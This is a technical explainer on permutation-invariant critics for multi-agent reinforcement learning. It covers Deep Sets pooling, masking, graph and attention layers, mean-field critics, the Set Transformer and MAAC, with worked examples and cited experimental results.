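In the countable proof, φ gives record number c the code 4⁻ᶜ. A team with records 1 and 3 has the summed code 4⁻¹ + 4⁻³, which is 0.101 in base 4. Each digit shows whether the corresponding record is present, so a single number identifies the whole team. The proof assumes that no record appears twice. If records could repeat, four agents with record 2 would have the same code as one agent with record 1. Using a base larger than the number of agents avoids this.

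This construction is useless for a real critic. A 32-bit number stores about 24 binary digits, or 12 digits in base 4, so the code could track only about a dozen possible records. The encoder's output also has to change abruptly between similar records, whereas neural networks with the usual activation functions compute continuous functions. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) made this objection in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* and argued that only results for continuous φ and ρ are a reliable guide to practice.

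The proof for continuous values extends the example with two agents. For n agents, each with one number between 0 and 1, φ lists the powers of that number:

φ(x) = (1, x, x², …, xⁿ)

The sums of these powers determine the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are the agents' numbers. The roots change continuously with the coefficients, so the map from code back to team is continuous, and ρ can be that map followed by the function the critic should compute. This code has n + 1 entries, but the first is always n, so n entries are enough for a team of fixed size. For agents whose records are vectors, Zaheer and colleagues proved the slightly weaker result that the same form can approximate any continuous invariant function as closely as desired.

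### How wide the summed code must be

Wagstaff and colleagues showed in 2019 that n entries are also the minimum if φ and ρ must be continuous and the critic must be able to represent every continuous invariant function of n numbers. Some functions need far fewer entries (the sum needs one), but a function as simple as the maximum needs all n.

The argument for the maximum, slightly rearranged, shows that a continuous summed code needs at least n entries for ρ to recover the largest of n numbers exactly. If ρ can do this for every team, two teams with the same code must have the same largest number. Replacing that number in both teams with the same very low one changes both codes by the same amount, so the codes stay equal and the second-largest numbers must match too. Repeating this shows that the two teams were identical. Every team therefore needs its own code, which a theorem of topology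 shows is impossible for a continuous code with fewer than n entries.

An exact answer is more than a critic needs, and the maximum is easy to approximate. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, give a formula that uses a code with a single entry:

max(X) ≈ (1/a) log( eᵃˣ¹ + … + eᵃˣⁿ )

The error is at most log(n)/a, which is about 0.023 for ten agents and a = 100. But a narrow code provably cannot even approximate some other functions.

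The distance between two agents is one example. Suppose both agents are between −1 and 1, and the code is a single number. Because φ is continuous, some position t has a code halfway between φ(−1) and φ(1). Two agents standing together at t then have the same summed code as two agents at −1 and 1. The true distances are 0 and 2, so any ρ is wrong by at least 1 for one of the teams, and its worst-case error is no lower than that of a critic that always outputs 1. The 2021 paper extends this to any number of agents with a function that sorts their positions and alternately adds and subtracts them. Distances matter in most tasks in this literature because they determine collisions.

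In practice, the required width seems to grow with the team but can stay below n. In the 2019 paper, Wagstaff and colleagues trained Deep Sets networks to predict the median of a list, varying the list length and code width and averaging 500 runs per setting. The error fell as the code became wider, then levelled off at a width that was smaller than the list length but grew roughly linearly with it. They attribute this to the networks learning to estimate the median for the kind of data they had trained on, which takes less information than computing it exactly. They also warn that a code with n entries may not be enough in practice, since training may fail to find a suitable φ and ρ even where they exist.

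### Sum, mean or maximum

A critic can also pool the codes by taking their mean or the largest value of each entry. Both operations ignore order, but they discard more information than the sum. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) shows that when the records come from a countable set, the sum can preserve the whole collection, the mean only the proportion of each record, and the maximum only which distinct records are present.

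The table shows whether a suitable φ can make the pooled codes of two teams differ.

| Teams | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {1, 4} and {1, 1, 4, 4} | Yes | No | No |
| {1, 1, 4} and {1, 4, 4} | Yes | Yes | No |

Training can't change a "No". The mean code of {1, 4}, (φ(1) + φ(4))/2, equals that of {1, 1, 4, 4}, (2φ(1) + 2φ(4))/4, for every φ. The maximum can't separate the teams in the last two rows because repeating a record never changes the largest value.

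For a team of fixed size, the mean keeps the same information as the sum because it is the sum divided by a constant. If team size varies, ρ also needs the number of agents to recover the sum. The maximum works well when the value depends on whether any agent has reached a landmark, for example, but it is a poor choice when the value depends on how many agents are attacking the same opponent.

A critic can also use several kinds of pooling at once. *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* (2020) proves that telling apart all collections of n real numbers takes at least n continuous pooled statistics, and it proposes a graph network that combines the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation. For example, the teams {1, 4} and {2, 3} both have a mean of 2.5, but their standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.5.

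In graph classification experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues found that their network with sum pooling fitted the training data almost perfectly, while networks with weaker pooling often did not. This supports using a sum where exact counts matter. But a critic also has to train stably on targets that keep changing, and the size of the summed codes can make that harder.

### Absent and dead agents

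Programs usually store a team in arrays of fixed size, with rows for agents that have died or never joined. The critic needs a mask, a number mᵢ that is 1 for a live agent and 0 for a missing one. The pooled codes are then

sum: Σ mᵢφ(xᵢ)

mean: Σ mᵢφ(xᵢ) / Σ mᵢ

maximum: the largest value of each entry of φ(xᵢ) among agents with mᵢ = 1

A zero-filled record for a missing agent can still change the pooled result, because φ can map zeros to a nonzero code. For example, if φ(x) = x + 1, the two live agents have records 1 and 4, and the missing agent's record is 0, then the codes are 2, 5 and 1. Without a mask, the sum is 8 instead of 7, and the mean is 2.67 instead of 3.5.

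Replacing the missing agent's code with zeros gives the correct sum, but not always the correct maximum. If the live agents' codes are −3 and −2, the maximum should be −2, but the added zero makes it 0. Programs therefore usually fill masked entries with a very large negative number before taking the maximum. Zeros are safe if φ ends in a ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because no live code can be below zero. Programs that take the mean must also avoid dividing by zero when no agent is left.

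A graph network has to mask missing agents in every layer, because a missing agent must not contribute to its teammates' codes and its own row can become nonzero again if the layer adds a constant.

With mean or max pooling, a mask also hides the number of losses from the critic. In a battle, four survivors with records {1, 1, 4, 4} would look the same as two with {1, 4}, although the larger group may be much more likely to win. The critic can take the number of live agents as an extra input, or keep dead agents in the pool, flagged as dead. Wagstaff and colleagues proved in 2019 that, with sum pooling, a code with n entries is enough for teams of up to n agents, at least when each record is a single number.

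### The permutation invariant critic, layer by layer

In plain Deep Sets, φ receives one agent at a time, so ρ must compute every interaction between agents from the pooled code. The permutation invariant critic (PIC) of Liu and colleagues lets agents' codes influence each other before pooling. It treats the team as a graph in which each agent is a node and a line between two nodes means their data interact.

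The input is a matrix with one row per agent, and each row contains that agent's observation and action. A graph convolution layer then computes a new code for each agent from its own code and those of its neighbours. In the complete graph that Liu and colleagues use, every agent is connected to every other, and the layer is

hᵢ′ = σ( hᵢ W_self + (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ hⱼ W_other )

Here hᵢ is agent i's current code, σ is a ReLU, and W_self and W_other are trainable weight matrices shared by all agents. The separate W_self lets the layer treat an agent's own data differently from its teammates'.

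With two agents and one number per agent, the layer is easy to compute by hand. Let h = (1, 3), W_self = 2 and W_other = 1:

agent 1: 2 × 1 + ½ × 3 = 3.5

agent 2: 2 × 3 + ½ × 1 = 6.5

The ReLU leaves these positive numbers unchanged, so the output is (3.5, 6.5). If the input is (3, 1), the same calculation gives (6.5, 3.5), as equivariance requires.

This holds for any number of agents. H is the matrix of codes, A is the matrix that has a 1 wherever two agents are connected, and P is a matrix that reorders rows. The layer is F(H) = σ( (1/n) A H W_other + H W_self ). The proof has three steps.

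1. Reorder the input. The layer then computes σ( (1/n) A P H W_other + P H W_self ).

2. Move P to the front. In a complete graph, relabelling the agents leaves the connections unchanged, so AP = PA. The expression becomes σ( P [ (1/n) A H W_other + H W_self ] ).

3. Take P outside σ. The ReLU acts on each number separately, so reordering rows before or after it gives the same result. Hence F(PH) = P F(H).

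Liu and colleagues attribute this property to the shared weights, but it also depends on the graph. If agents are connected only to their nearest neighbours, step 2 fails unless the program also reorders the rows and columns of A. Liu and colleagues tried such graphs and got better results with the complete graph.

PIC stacks two of these layers. Each layer is equivariant, so the stack is too. Max pooling then takes the largest value in each column, which removes the order, and a fully connected final layer turns the result into a Q-value. In the example, the pooled value is 6.5 for both orderings, so the final layer gives the same Q-value. Mean pooling would also make the critic invariant, but an example command in the code published by Liu, Yeh and Schwing selects max pooling. For teams with different types of agent, they add a type label to each record.

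Max pooling discards less in PIC than in plain Deep Sets, because each agent's code already contains information about its teammates. For example, the codes of the teams {1, 1, 4} and {1, 4, 4} have the same maximum under any φ. After one layer with the weights above, the pooled codes differ, because the largest value is 8 + (1 + 1)/3 = 8.67 for the first team and 8 + (1 + 4)/3 = 9.67 for the second.

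### A graph layer without a graph

On a complete graph, PIC's layer is the same as an equivariant layer from *Deep Sets*. Zaheer and colleagues asked which ordinary network layers are equivariant when each agent has a single number. Such a layer multiplies the list of numbers by a square matrix Θ and applies an activation function. They proved that the layer is equivariant exactly when all entries on the diagonal of Θ are equal and all the other entries are equal:

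Θ = λI + γ11ᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. The two-agent case shows why. If Θ has rows (a, b) and (c, d), the input (x₁, x₂) gives (ax₁ + bx₂, cx₁ + dx₂). Swapping the inputs swaps the outputs for every x₁ and x₂ only if a = d and b = c.

The connection matrix of a complete graph has ones everywhere except on the diagonal, so A = 11ᵀ − I. Substituting this into PIC's layer and collecting terms gives

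λ = W_self − W_other/n and γ = W_other/n.

In the worked example, λ = 1.5 and γ = 0.5. The numbers 1 and 3 add up to 4, so the outputs are 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5 and 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5, as before. When agents have vectors instead of single numbers, λ and γ become matrices, but the calculation is the same.

So PIC in its standard form is a stack of Deep Sets layers followed by a pool, and the graph adds nothing more. The equivalence also lets a program compute each layer by adding up all the codes once and subtracting each agent's own, so the work grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than the number of pairs.

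The equivalence also shows how much freedom the symmetry removes. With 100 agents and one number each, an unrestricted layer has 10,000 weights, while an equivariant one has two. Liu and colleagues report similar savings for their full critics:

| Agents | MLP critic | PIC |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 44,000 parameters | about 40,000 parameters |
| 100 | 413,000 parameters | 46,000 parameters |

Nearly all the growth in the MLP critic comes from its first layer. In cooperative navigation with 100 agents, each agent contributes 26 numbers for its observation and five for its action, so the input has 3,100 numbers. Connecting these to 128 hidden units takes 396,800 weights, while the second layer has 16,384. The sizes of PIC's matrices don't depend on the number of agents, so its small rise from 40,000 to 46,000 parameters must have another cause, probably longer input vectors for each agent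 in the larger task.

PIC pools vectors of 128 numbers even in teams of 200 agents. Wagstaff and colleagues proved a limit for max pooling similar to the one for sums, so a plain encoder with a pool this narrow could not represent every invariant function of 200 agents. Their proof doesn't cover critics that combine information across agents before pooling, and the value function in a navigation task is probably much simpler than the worst case.

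### Pooling around one agent

PIC values the whole team, whereas a critic for a single agent should ignore only the order of the others. Li and colleagues build this into a Deep Sets critic whose encoder receives two agents' states at once:

Q(s, s₁, …, sₘ, a) = h( (1/m) Σⱼ φ(s, sⱼ, a) )

Here s is the agent's own state, s₁ to sₘ are the states of the m other agents, and a describes the action. The network h serves as ρ. The policy network has the same structure.

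Giving φ the states of both the agent and a teammate makes their interactions much easier to learn. For example, φ could output 1 if the two are closer than some distance and 0 otherwise, so the mean would be the fraction of teammates within that distance. An encoder that receives one agent at a time can't compute this directly, so its pooled code has to preserve enough about everyone's position for the next network to compute it. However, evaluating all n agents with pairwise inputs takes n(n − 1) passes through φ, compared with n in plain Deep Sets.

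Li and colleagues use the mean because they treat a large team as a sample from a population. As the team grows, the average code approaches the population's expected code and the critic has a well-defined limit, whereas a sum would keep growing. They also argue that averaging suits homogeneous agents better than graph convolution does and needs fewer parameters.

### The mean-field critic

A more drastic simplification came from Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic for agent j receives the state, the agent's own action and only the average action of its neighbours:

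Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ), where āʲ = (1/m) Σₖ aᵏ

Each action is a list with a 1 in the place of the chosen option and 0 elsewhere, so the average, ā, gives the fraction of neighbours that chose each option. If three of four neighbours choose up and one chooses down, ā = (0.75, 0.25). With 100 agents and five possible actions, the action input shrinks from 500 numbers to ten.

In one of the paper's examples, nine agents on a three-by-three grid, whose edges wrap around, each choose up or down. An agent's reward is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether zero, one, two, three or four of its neighbours made the same choice. The critic therefore needs only the agent's own action and the fractions of its neighbours that chose up and down. With ā = (0.75, 0.25), up earns 1 and down earns −1.

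Yang and colleagues derive the critic in two steps. They first assume that an agent's Q-value is the average of separate terms, one for each neighbour:

Qʲ(s, a) = (1/m) Σₖ Qʲ(s, aʲ, aᵏ)

They then write each neighbour's action as the average plus a deviation and expand Q around the average. The deviations sum to zero, so the first-order term disappears. They show that the second-order remainder is bounded if Q is smooth, and argue that these remainders tend to cancel among similar agents.

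The second step need not lose any accuracy when actions are coded as ones and zeros. The average of the pairwise terms is then each option's Q-value weighted by the fraction of neighbours that chose it, which can be computed exactly from ā. The first step, which assumes that the value is an average of pairwise terms, is more restrictive. Suppose a box moves only when an agent and both its neighbours push. If the agent pushes, the value is 1 when both neighbours push and 0 when one or neither does. An average of pairwise terms that gives the correct values for two and zero pushing neighbours must give 0.5 for one. *Many Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2021) also identifies the pairwise assumption as a possible source of significant error. However, a neural network that takes ā as its input could learn the correct values, because it is not limited to averages of pairwise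 terms.

Once the actions are averaged into ā, no network can recover which neighbour took which action. Suppose one neighbour is next to the box and the other is far away. If exactly one of them pushes, ā is the same whichever it is, but only the nearby one can move the box. The critic's output therefore stays the same when neighbours swap actions but keep their states, which is more invariance than the task's symmetry justifies. Averaging the actions also leaves the rest of the input unchanged, so the critic is fully invariant only if the encoding of the state s ignores order too.

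With continuous actions, different sets can again have the same average, as {1, 4} and {2, 3} do. Two neighbours that push with forces −1 and +1 have the same average action as two that do nothing. Li and colleagues' critic can avoid this because it averages codes rather than raw data, and φ could include the square of each force in its code. Li and colleagues also object that the reason for averaging actions is unclear, and that choosing each agent's neighbours requires prior knowledge of the task.

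Yang and colleagues proved that learning with this critic converges to an equilibrium under assumptions that include a strong condition on every situation met in training. They found that this condition did not seem necessary in practice. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still starts from the same mean-action critic.

### Recent reasons to prefer the mean

The global-local layer, which Xu and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper on centralised policies, is a recent variant of the equivariant layer. They use it in the network that chooses actions, not in a critic, but the same pooling problem arises. For agent i the layer computes

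v(xᵢ) + tanh( u(mean of all x) )

where v and u are single linear layers shared by all agents. The first term depends only on the agent's own data, and the second is the same for everyone. PIC's layer has a similar structure but applies its activation function to the two parts together.

Xu and colleagues chose the mean because a sum grows with the number of agents and the maximum is not differentiable everywhere. Critics like PIC also train policies by passing gradients back through the pool, and for each entry of the code, the maximum passes a gradient only to the agent with the largest value. PIC's graph layers reduce this drawback because an agent's action also affects its teammates' codes.

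The tanh function keeps each entry of the shared term between −1 and 1, so the agent's own data usually dominate. For codes of 1 and 3, with weights of 2 in v and 1 in u, the mean is 2 and tanh(2) is about 0.96, so the outputs are about 2.96 and 6.96. If both codes were 100 times larger, the shared term would still add at most 1. This limit may suit a policy, which mostly needs local information, but in a critic it could hide large differences between team situations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the layer can't approximate every equivariant function.

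They tested their choices on a small prediction problem with 5, 10 or 20 agents. The correct output for each agent was its own input plus the mean, the sum or the maximum of everyone's inputs. They compared an MLP with equivariant networks that used each kind of pooling, with and without tanh, and averaged three runs. Max pooling with tanh was best on the maximum target. Mean pooling was best on the mean and sum targets, and it did better without tanh on the sum. On a fourth target that mixed all three, mean pooling with tanh was best.

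Mean pooling probably did better than sum pooling because training is easier when the pooled numbers are smaller. With 20 agents, a sum is 20 times as large as the mean, and so are the gradients of the weights that multiply it. Mean pooling can't have done better by keeping more information, because for a fixed number of agents the two differ only by a constant factor, which the next layer's weights can absorb.

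## How do attention-based critics ignore order?

In PIC's graph layer, every teammate counts equally towards an agent's new code. An attention layer instead takes a weighted average, with weights computed from the agents' data, so a nearby teammate can count for more than a distant one. The layer is equivariant because these weights don't depend on the agents' places in the list.

### Queries, keys and values

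An attention layer starts with one code per agent and multiplies each code by three trainable matrices, which all agents share. This gives every agent a query q, a key k and a value v. (This "value" is a vector of data to pass on, not an estimate of future reward.) The score of agent j for agent i is the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ, the sum of the products of matching entries. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and agent i's output is the weighted average of the values:

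αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Suppose agents A, B and C stand on a line, and each code contains the agent's position x, its square x², the constant 1 and the agent's health. The three matrices could then produce these vectors:

| Agent | Position | Query (2x, −1) | Key (x, x²) | Value (health) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 10 |
| B | 1 | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | 20 |
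| C | 3 | (6, −1) | (3, 9) | 60 |

B's query gives a score of 0 for A, 1 for B itself and −3 for C. The exponentials are 1, 2.718 and 0.050, so the weights are 0.265, 0.721 and 0.013. B's output is 0.265 × 10 + 0.721 × 20 + 0.013 × 60, or about 17.9. The same steps give 12.7 for A and 59.3 for C.

With these queries and keys, each output is an average of health that gives more weight to nearby agents. The score 2xᵢxⱼ − xⱼ² equals xᵢ² − (xᵢ − xⱼ)². The term xᵢ² is the same for every j and cancels in the softmax, so the weight falls as the squared distance between the two agents grows. A trained layer can represent this weighting, though it might learn quite different weights.

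In practice, attention layers usually divide the scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key vector, which keeps the softmax from putting nearly all the weight on one agent too early in training. They also run several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, and join the results.

Attention also needs a mask for dead or missing agents. If C dies and the program fills its row with zeros, B's score for C becomes 0, but exp(0) is 1, so C still gets 21% of B's weight. As with max pooling, the program has to fill the masked scores with a very large negative number.

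### Why self-attention is equivariant

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same agents. Let H be the matrix with one agent's code per row, and let P be a matrix that reorders the rows. The layer computes Q = HW_Q, K = HW_K and V = HW_V, then softmax(QKᵀ)V, with the softmax applied to each row. This formula omits the scale factor, which doesn't affect the proof.

1. Reorder the input to PH. The weight matrices act on each row separately, so the queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV.

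2. The score matrix becomes PQ(PK)ᵀ = P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ. Its rows and columns are now in the new order, but each pair of agents keeps its score.

3. The softmax divides each exponential by the total of its row, and that total doesn't depend on the order of the row. The weights therefore become PAPᵀ, where A is the original weight matrix.

4. Multiplying by the reordered values gives PAPᵀPV. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, this is PAV, the original output with its rows reordered.

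In the example, listing the agents as C, A, B gives the outputs 59.3, 12.7 and 17.9. Several attention heads in parallel are also equivariant, and so is any later step that applies the same function to each row. The critic then needs only an invariant pool at the end to produce one number for the team.

The matrix A plays the same role as the connection matrix in a graph network. When the agents are reordered, a program has to reorder a fixed graph to match, but an attention layer automatically computes the reordered A from the new list. The size of the layer's learned weight matrices doesn't depend on the number of agents.

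### Position and identity codes

Transformers usually process text, where word order matters, so they add a position code to each input, a vector that depends on its place in the sequence. In a critic for interchangeable agents, this code makes the output depend on the order in which the agents are listed, which attention alone ignores. Suppose the code adds 2 to the score of whichever agent is listed first. B's output is then 12.9 for the list A, B, C and 21.2 for the list C, B, A. Without the code, it is 17.9 for both.

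In *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) measured how strongly transformer policies trained on cooperative navigation with three agents can depend on learned identity and position codes. When they shuffled the list of agents and matched each action back to its agent, about half of the agents' preferred actions changed, averaged over three training runs. With a penalty on order dependence, about a fifth changed, but the penalty also pushed the agents towards all choosing the same action. They tested policies, but a critic with the same codes would have the same architectural weakness.

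Some critics include agent identities on purpose. *A-MADiff* (2026), a method for scheduling generative-AI tasks across a mobile network, uses self-attention to summarise the other agents, then adds a one-hot identity (a list with a 1 in the agent's own place and 0 elsewhere). The critic can therefore assign different values to two schedulers in the same situation, which is reasonable if they run on different hardware.

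### The Set Transformer

In *Set Transformer*, Lee et al. (2018) built an entire invariant network out of attention. They designed it for sets in general, such as collections of images or points, but a critic can use the same parts.

The basic part is a block with two inputs, X and Y. The rows of X provide the queries, and the rows of Y provide the keys and values:

H = LayerNorm( X + Multihead(X, Y, Y) )

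MAB(X, Y) = LayerNorm( H + rFF(H) )

Multihead is attention with several heads, rFF is a small network that processes each row separately, and LayerNorm rescales each row to a standard mean and spread. Adding back X and H lets each row keep its own data alongside what it receives from the others. The block has no positional encodings, so MAB(X, X) is a permutation-equivariant self-attention layer.

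Self-attention on n agents computes n² scores. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues introduced m trainable vectors called inducing points, which act as a fixed set of intermediaries. The block has two steps:

H = MAB(I, X)

output = MAB(X, H)

In the first step, each inducing point in I takes a weighted average over the agents. Reordering the agents moves their keys and values together, so H stays the same. In the second step, each agent attends to H with its own query, which makes the output equivariant. The two steps compute 2nm scores, compared with n² for full self-attention. With 16 inducing points, 1,000 agents require 32,000 scores instead of a million, but ten agents require 320 instead of 100. Inducing points therefore reduce the number of scores only when the team has more than 2m agents.

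The last part is the pool. Instead of taking a plain mean or maximum, the network learns a seed vector and uses it as the query in one more attention block:

pooled code = MAB(seed, rFF(Z))

Here Z holds the agents' codes after the earlier layers. The result is invariant to the agents' order for the same reason as H. If the seed's query is zero, every agent gets a score of 0 and the attention step returns the ordinary mean of the values. Training can move the result away from this mean if some agents matter more to the answer than others.

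Lee and colleagues proved that the Set Transformer can approximate any permutation-invariant function. However, their proof disables the attention between elements and relies on the Deep Sets theorem, so it doesn't show that attention adds expressive power. The proof also replaces the softmax with another function to produce a sum. Like the mean, softmax attention can't detect a change in team size when every agent is duplicated, because duplication doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the weighted average.

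### What attention makes easier

Attention has a practical advantage over a single round of pooling because it gives each agent its own summary of the team, whereas a pooled code is the same for every agent. In the example above, if C walks from position 3 to 1.5, B's output rises because C's health now gets more weight, while the team's mean health stays at 30. A Deep Sets critic could learn the same dependence, but only by decoding it from the pooled code.

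Like attention, the pairwise encoder that Li and colleagues used compares two agents directly. It is more flexible because a whole network processes each pair, but attention takes much less computation because it compares a pair only through a dot product.

The clearest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained networks to count the different characters in a set of six to ten handwritten images. The networks had to compare the images with each other, because two drawings of the same character count once. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

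| Layers before the pool | Pool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each image separately | Mean | 43.8% |
| Deep Sets equivariant layers, using the mean | Mean | 46.2% |
| Each image separately | Attention to a seed | 45.7% |
| Self-attention | Mean | 56.6% |
| Self-attention | Attention to a seed | 60.4% |

Most of the gain came from letting the images interact before pooling. The second row is particularly relevant to critics because it uses Deep Sets equivariant layers, the same kind PIC uses on a complete graph. These layers allow some interaction, but each image receives essentially the same average of the others, and accuracy barely improved.

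Simple pooling is still better when it fits the task. For predicting the largest of up to ten numbers between 0 and 100, max pooling had an average error of 0.14, the Set Transformer 0.21 and mean pooling 2.13. For recognising three-dimensional objects from 5,000 points each, a network with no attention reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for the Set Transformer with inducing points and a seed. Lee and colleagues suggest that sets this large contain enough information to classify the objects without modelling interactions between points. Similarly, a critic may not need to model interactions between agents that hardly affect one another.

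### The Multi-Actor-Attention-Critic

Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put attention into a centralised critic. Their method, MAAC, estimates a separate Q-value for each agent, so it also works when agents have different rewards. For agent i the critic computes

Qᵢ = fᵢ( gᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ), xᵢ )

xᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ αᵢⱼ h( V gⱼ(oⱼ, aⱼ) )

The encoder gᵢ is a one-layer network that turns agent i's observation and action into a code. The matrix V and the function h, a variant of the ReLU, turn each teammate's code into a value vector. The vector xᵢ is the attention-weighted average of these value vectors over all agents except i. The query comes from agent i's code and the keys from the others' codes. A two-layer network, fᵢ, then combines xᵢ with agent i's own code. Iqbal and Sha used four attention heads.

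Although xᵢ is a sum, this critic ignores the order of the other agents only if they also share their encoders. Iqbal and Sha state that all agents share the matrices for queries, keys and values, but their equations give each agent its own encoder gᵢ and output network fᵢ. If two teammates swap records, each record passes through a different encoder, so xᵢ can change.

Suppose that agent 2's encoder returns x, agent 3's encoder returns 2x, the attention weights are equal, and V and h leave their inputs unchanged. If agent 2's record is 1 and agent 3's is 4, agent 1 receives (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5. If agents 2 and 3 trade places, so that their records are 4 and 1, agent 1 receives (4 + 2)/2 = 3. With one shared encoder that returns x, agent 1 would receive (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 in both cases.

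| What the agents share | What reordering the records does |
|---|---|
| Query, key and value matrices (MAAC) | Can change every agent's Q-value |
| These matrices and the encoders | Leaves Qᵢ unchanged if only agents other than i trade places |
| These matrices, the encoders and the output networks | Reorders the list of Q-values in the same way |

If a program lists the agents in a different order and moves each agent's networks along with its record, MAAC's values stay the same. This is true of any critic whose weights move with the agents, so it doesn't show whether the critic treats two situations as equivalent. In a task with several types of agent, sharing encoders within each type would make Qᵢ invariant to swaps between teammates of the same type.

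The critic in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora, 2025) is an example of the third row. It uses one encoder and one output network for all agents, with self-attention between them, so its list of Q-values is equivariant.

### Comparing an action with the alternatives

MAAC also uses the critic to work out how much one agent's action contributed. It subtracts a counterfactual baseline, an idea it takes from an earlier method called COMA. The baseline is the average Q-value over the actions that agent i could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed:

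Aᵢ = Qᵢ(o, a) − Σ π(a′ | oᵢ) Qᵢ(o, a′ and the others' actions)

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′. Suppose the agent pushes with probability 0.25 and waits otherwise, and the critic assigns Q-values of 10 to pushing and 4 to waiting. The baseline is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5, so the advantage is 4.5 for pushing and −1.5 for waiting, and training makes pushing more probable. If the teammates' actions added 20 to both Q-values, the advantages would stay the same, which keeps the agent from getting credit for its teammates' work.

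MAAC computes all of agent i's Q-values in one pass by removing the agent's action from its own input and having fᵢ output one value per action. The teammates' codes still include their actions. The baseline averages only over agent i's actions, so if Qᵢ doesn't depend on the order of the teammates, the advantage doesn't either.

A critic for V has no action inputs, so it needs another way to compare an agent's possible actions. *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) simulates one step for every action an agent could have taken, keeping the other agents' actions fixed. It then applies V to each resulting state and subtracts the policy-weighted average. An invariant V critic can therefore still be used to assign credit, but this requires a simulator that can branch from any state.

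### What the MAAC experiments found

Iqbal and Sha tested MAAC on three tasks in the multi-agent particle environment, with six training runs per method. They gave the methods roughly equal numbers of parameters and trained the main baselines with the same algorithm, soft actor-critic, which also rewards policies for staying somewhat random. One variant of MAAC fixed all the attention weights at 1/(n − 1), which makes xᵢ a plain mean.

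In cooperative navigation, adaptive weights made almost no difference:

| Critic | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|
| MAAC | −1.74 ± 0.05 |
| MAAC with equal weights | −1.76 ± 0.05 |
| COMA with soft actor-critic | −1.89 ± 0.07 |
| MADDPG with soft actor-critic | −2.09 ± 0.12 |

In the second task, treasure collection, six hunters pick up coloured treasure and deliver it to whichever of two banks matches its colour. The version with equal weights was again competitive. MAAC's advantage over MADDPG with soft actor-critic grew with the number of agents, from 17% with four to 98% with eight and 208% with twelve, relative to the range of rewards at each team size. Iqbal and Sha attribute this to MADDPG's long concatenated input, while MAAC selects relevant agents and compresses their data into a vector of constant length. Since equal weights did well with eight agents, the compression probably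 mattered more than the selection.

The third task, Rover-Tower, did need selection. Four rovers can't see their surroundings, and each depends on messages from one of four towers. The pairs change at random every episode, and each pair has its own reward. Equal weights did poorly because they give the relevant tower no more weight than any of the other six agents. With adaptive weights, the rover that Iqbal and Sha inspected put most of its attention on its own tower, although the critic had no labels identifying that tower during training. MADDPG did well with eight agents but, unlike MAAC, got worse as the team grew.

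These results support using attention when only a few teammates matter and which ones matter changes. They are weaker evidence for permutation invariance, because MAAC uses separate encoders, so none of the centralised critics in the comparison was fully invariant. They also suggest that averaging over teammates is a strong baseline when the whole team shares a reward, as it does in most tasks where people use invariant critics.

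### What attention costs

Self-attention computes a score for every pair of agents, so doubling the team quadruples the pairwise work. This work hardly matters for small teams. With ten agents and codes of 128 numbers, producing the queries, keys and values takes 3 × 10 × 128² = 491,520 multiplications, while the scores and weighted averages take only 2 × 10² × 128 = 25,600. With codes of this size, the pairwise work becomes larger than the rest above 192 agents.

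Memory can run out first, because training must store the attention weights for every record in a batch. With MAAC's settings of four heads and 1,024 records, a self-attention layer for 100 agents stores about 41 million weights, which take up 164 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. For 1,000 agents, the weights would take up about 16 gigabytes per layer. In a timing test with small layers, Lee and colleagues could not fit sets of more than 2,000 elements on their graphics processor without inducing points.

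A critic runs only during training, so its computation doesn't slow down the finished agents. Sinha and colleagues make this point about their critic, whose overhead they considered negligible when they trained it on networks of 50 agents. An agent's own neural network also has to run every time the agent acts.

SPECTra reduces the computation in the agents' networks by using what Park and colleagues call single-agent query attention. Only the observing agent has a query, while every entity it observes has a key and a value. For n entities and codes of length d, the attention step takes on the order of nd operations instead of n²d. In a battle of 20 against 20, an agent that observes everyone computes 40 scores per head instead of 1,600. As in pooling with a seed vector, the output does not depend on the order of the other entities, but the agent's own code replaces the seed.

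Park and colleagues compared single-query attention with full self-attention in five-against-five SMACv2 battles, using all three of the game's races. The single-query version performed better and needed less computation. They conclude that full self-attention needlessly increases the experience required. But their self-attention version averaged its outputs over all entities, so the observing agent's own data no longer stood out. This averaging could explain part of the difference.

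In battles of 20 against 20, UPDeT-QMIX, a rival method with self-attention, did much worse than SPECTra despite having more than three times as many parameters. The comparison is hard to interpret because UPDeT-QMIX combines the agents' values with a mixing network that depends on the order of the agents.

SPECTra's experiments concern networks that compute each agent's individual action values, not centralised critics. Its saving in attention scores doesn't fully carry over to such critics. A critic that evaluates all n agents needs n queries, and so computes about n² scores again. A critic that outputs a single team value can use one seed vector as its query and compute only n scores, but the agents' codes then don't interact before they are pooled.

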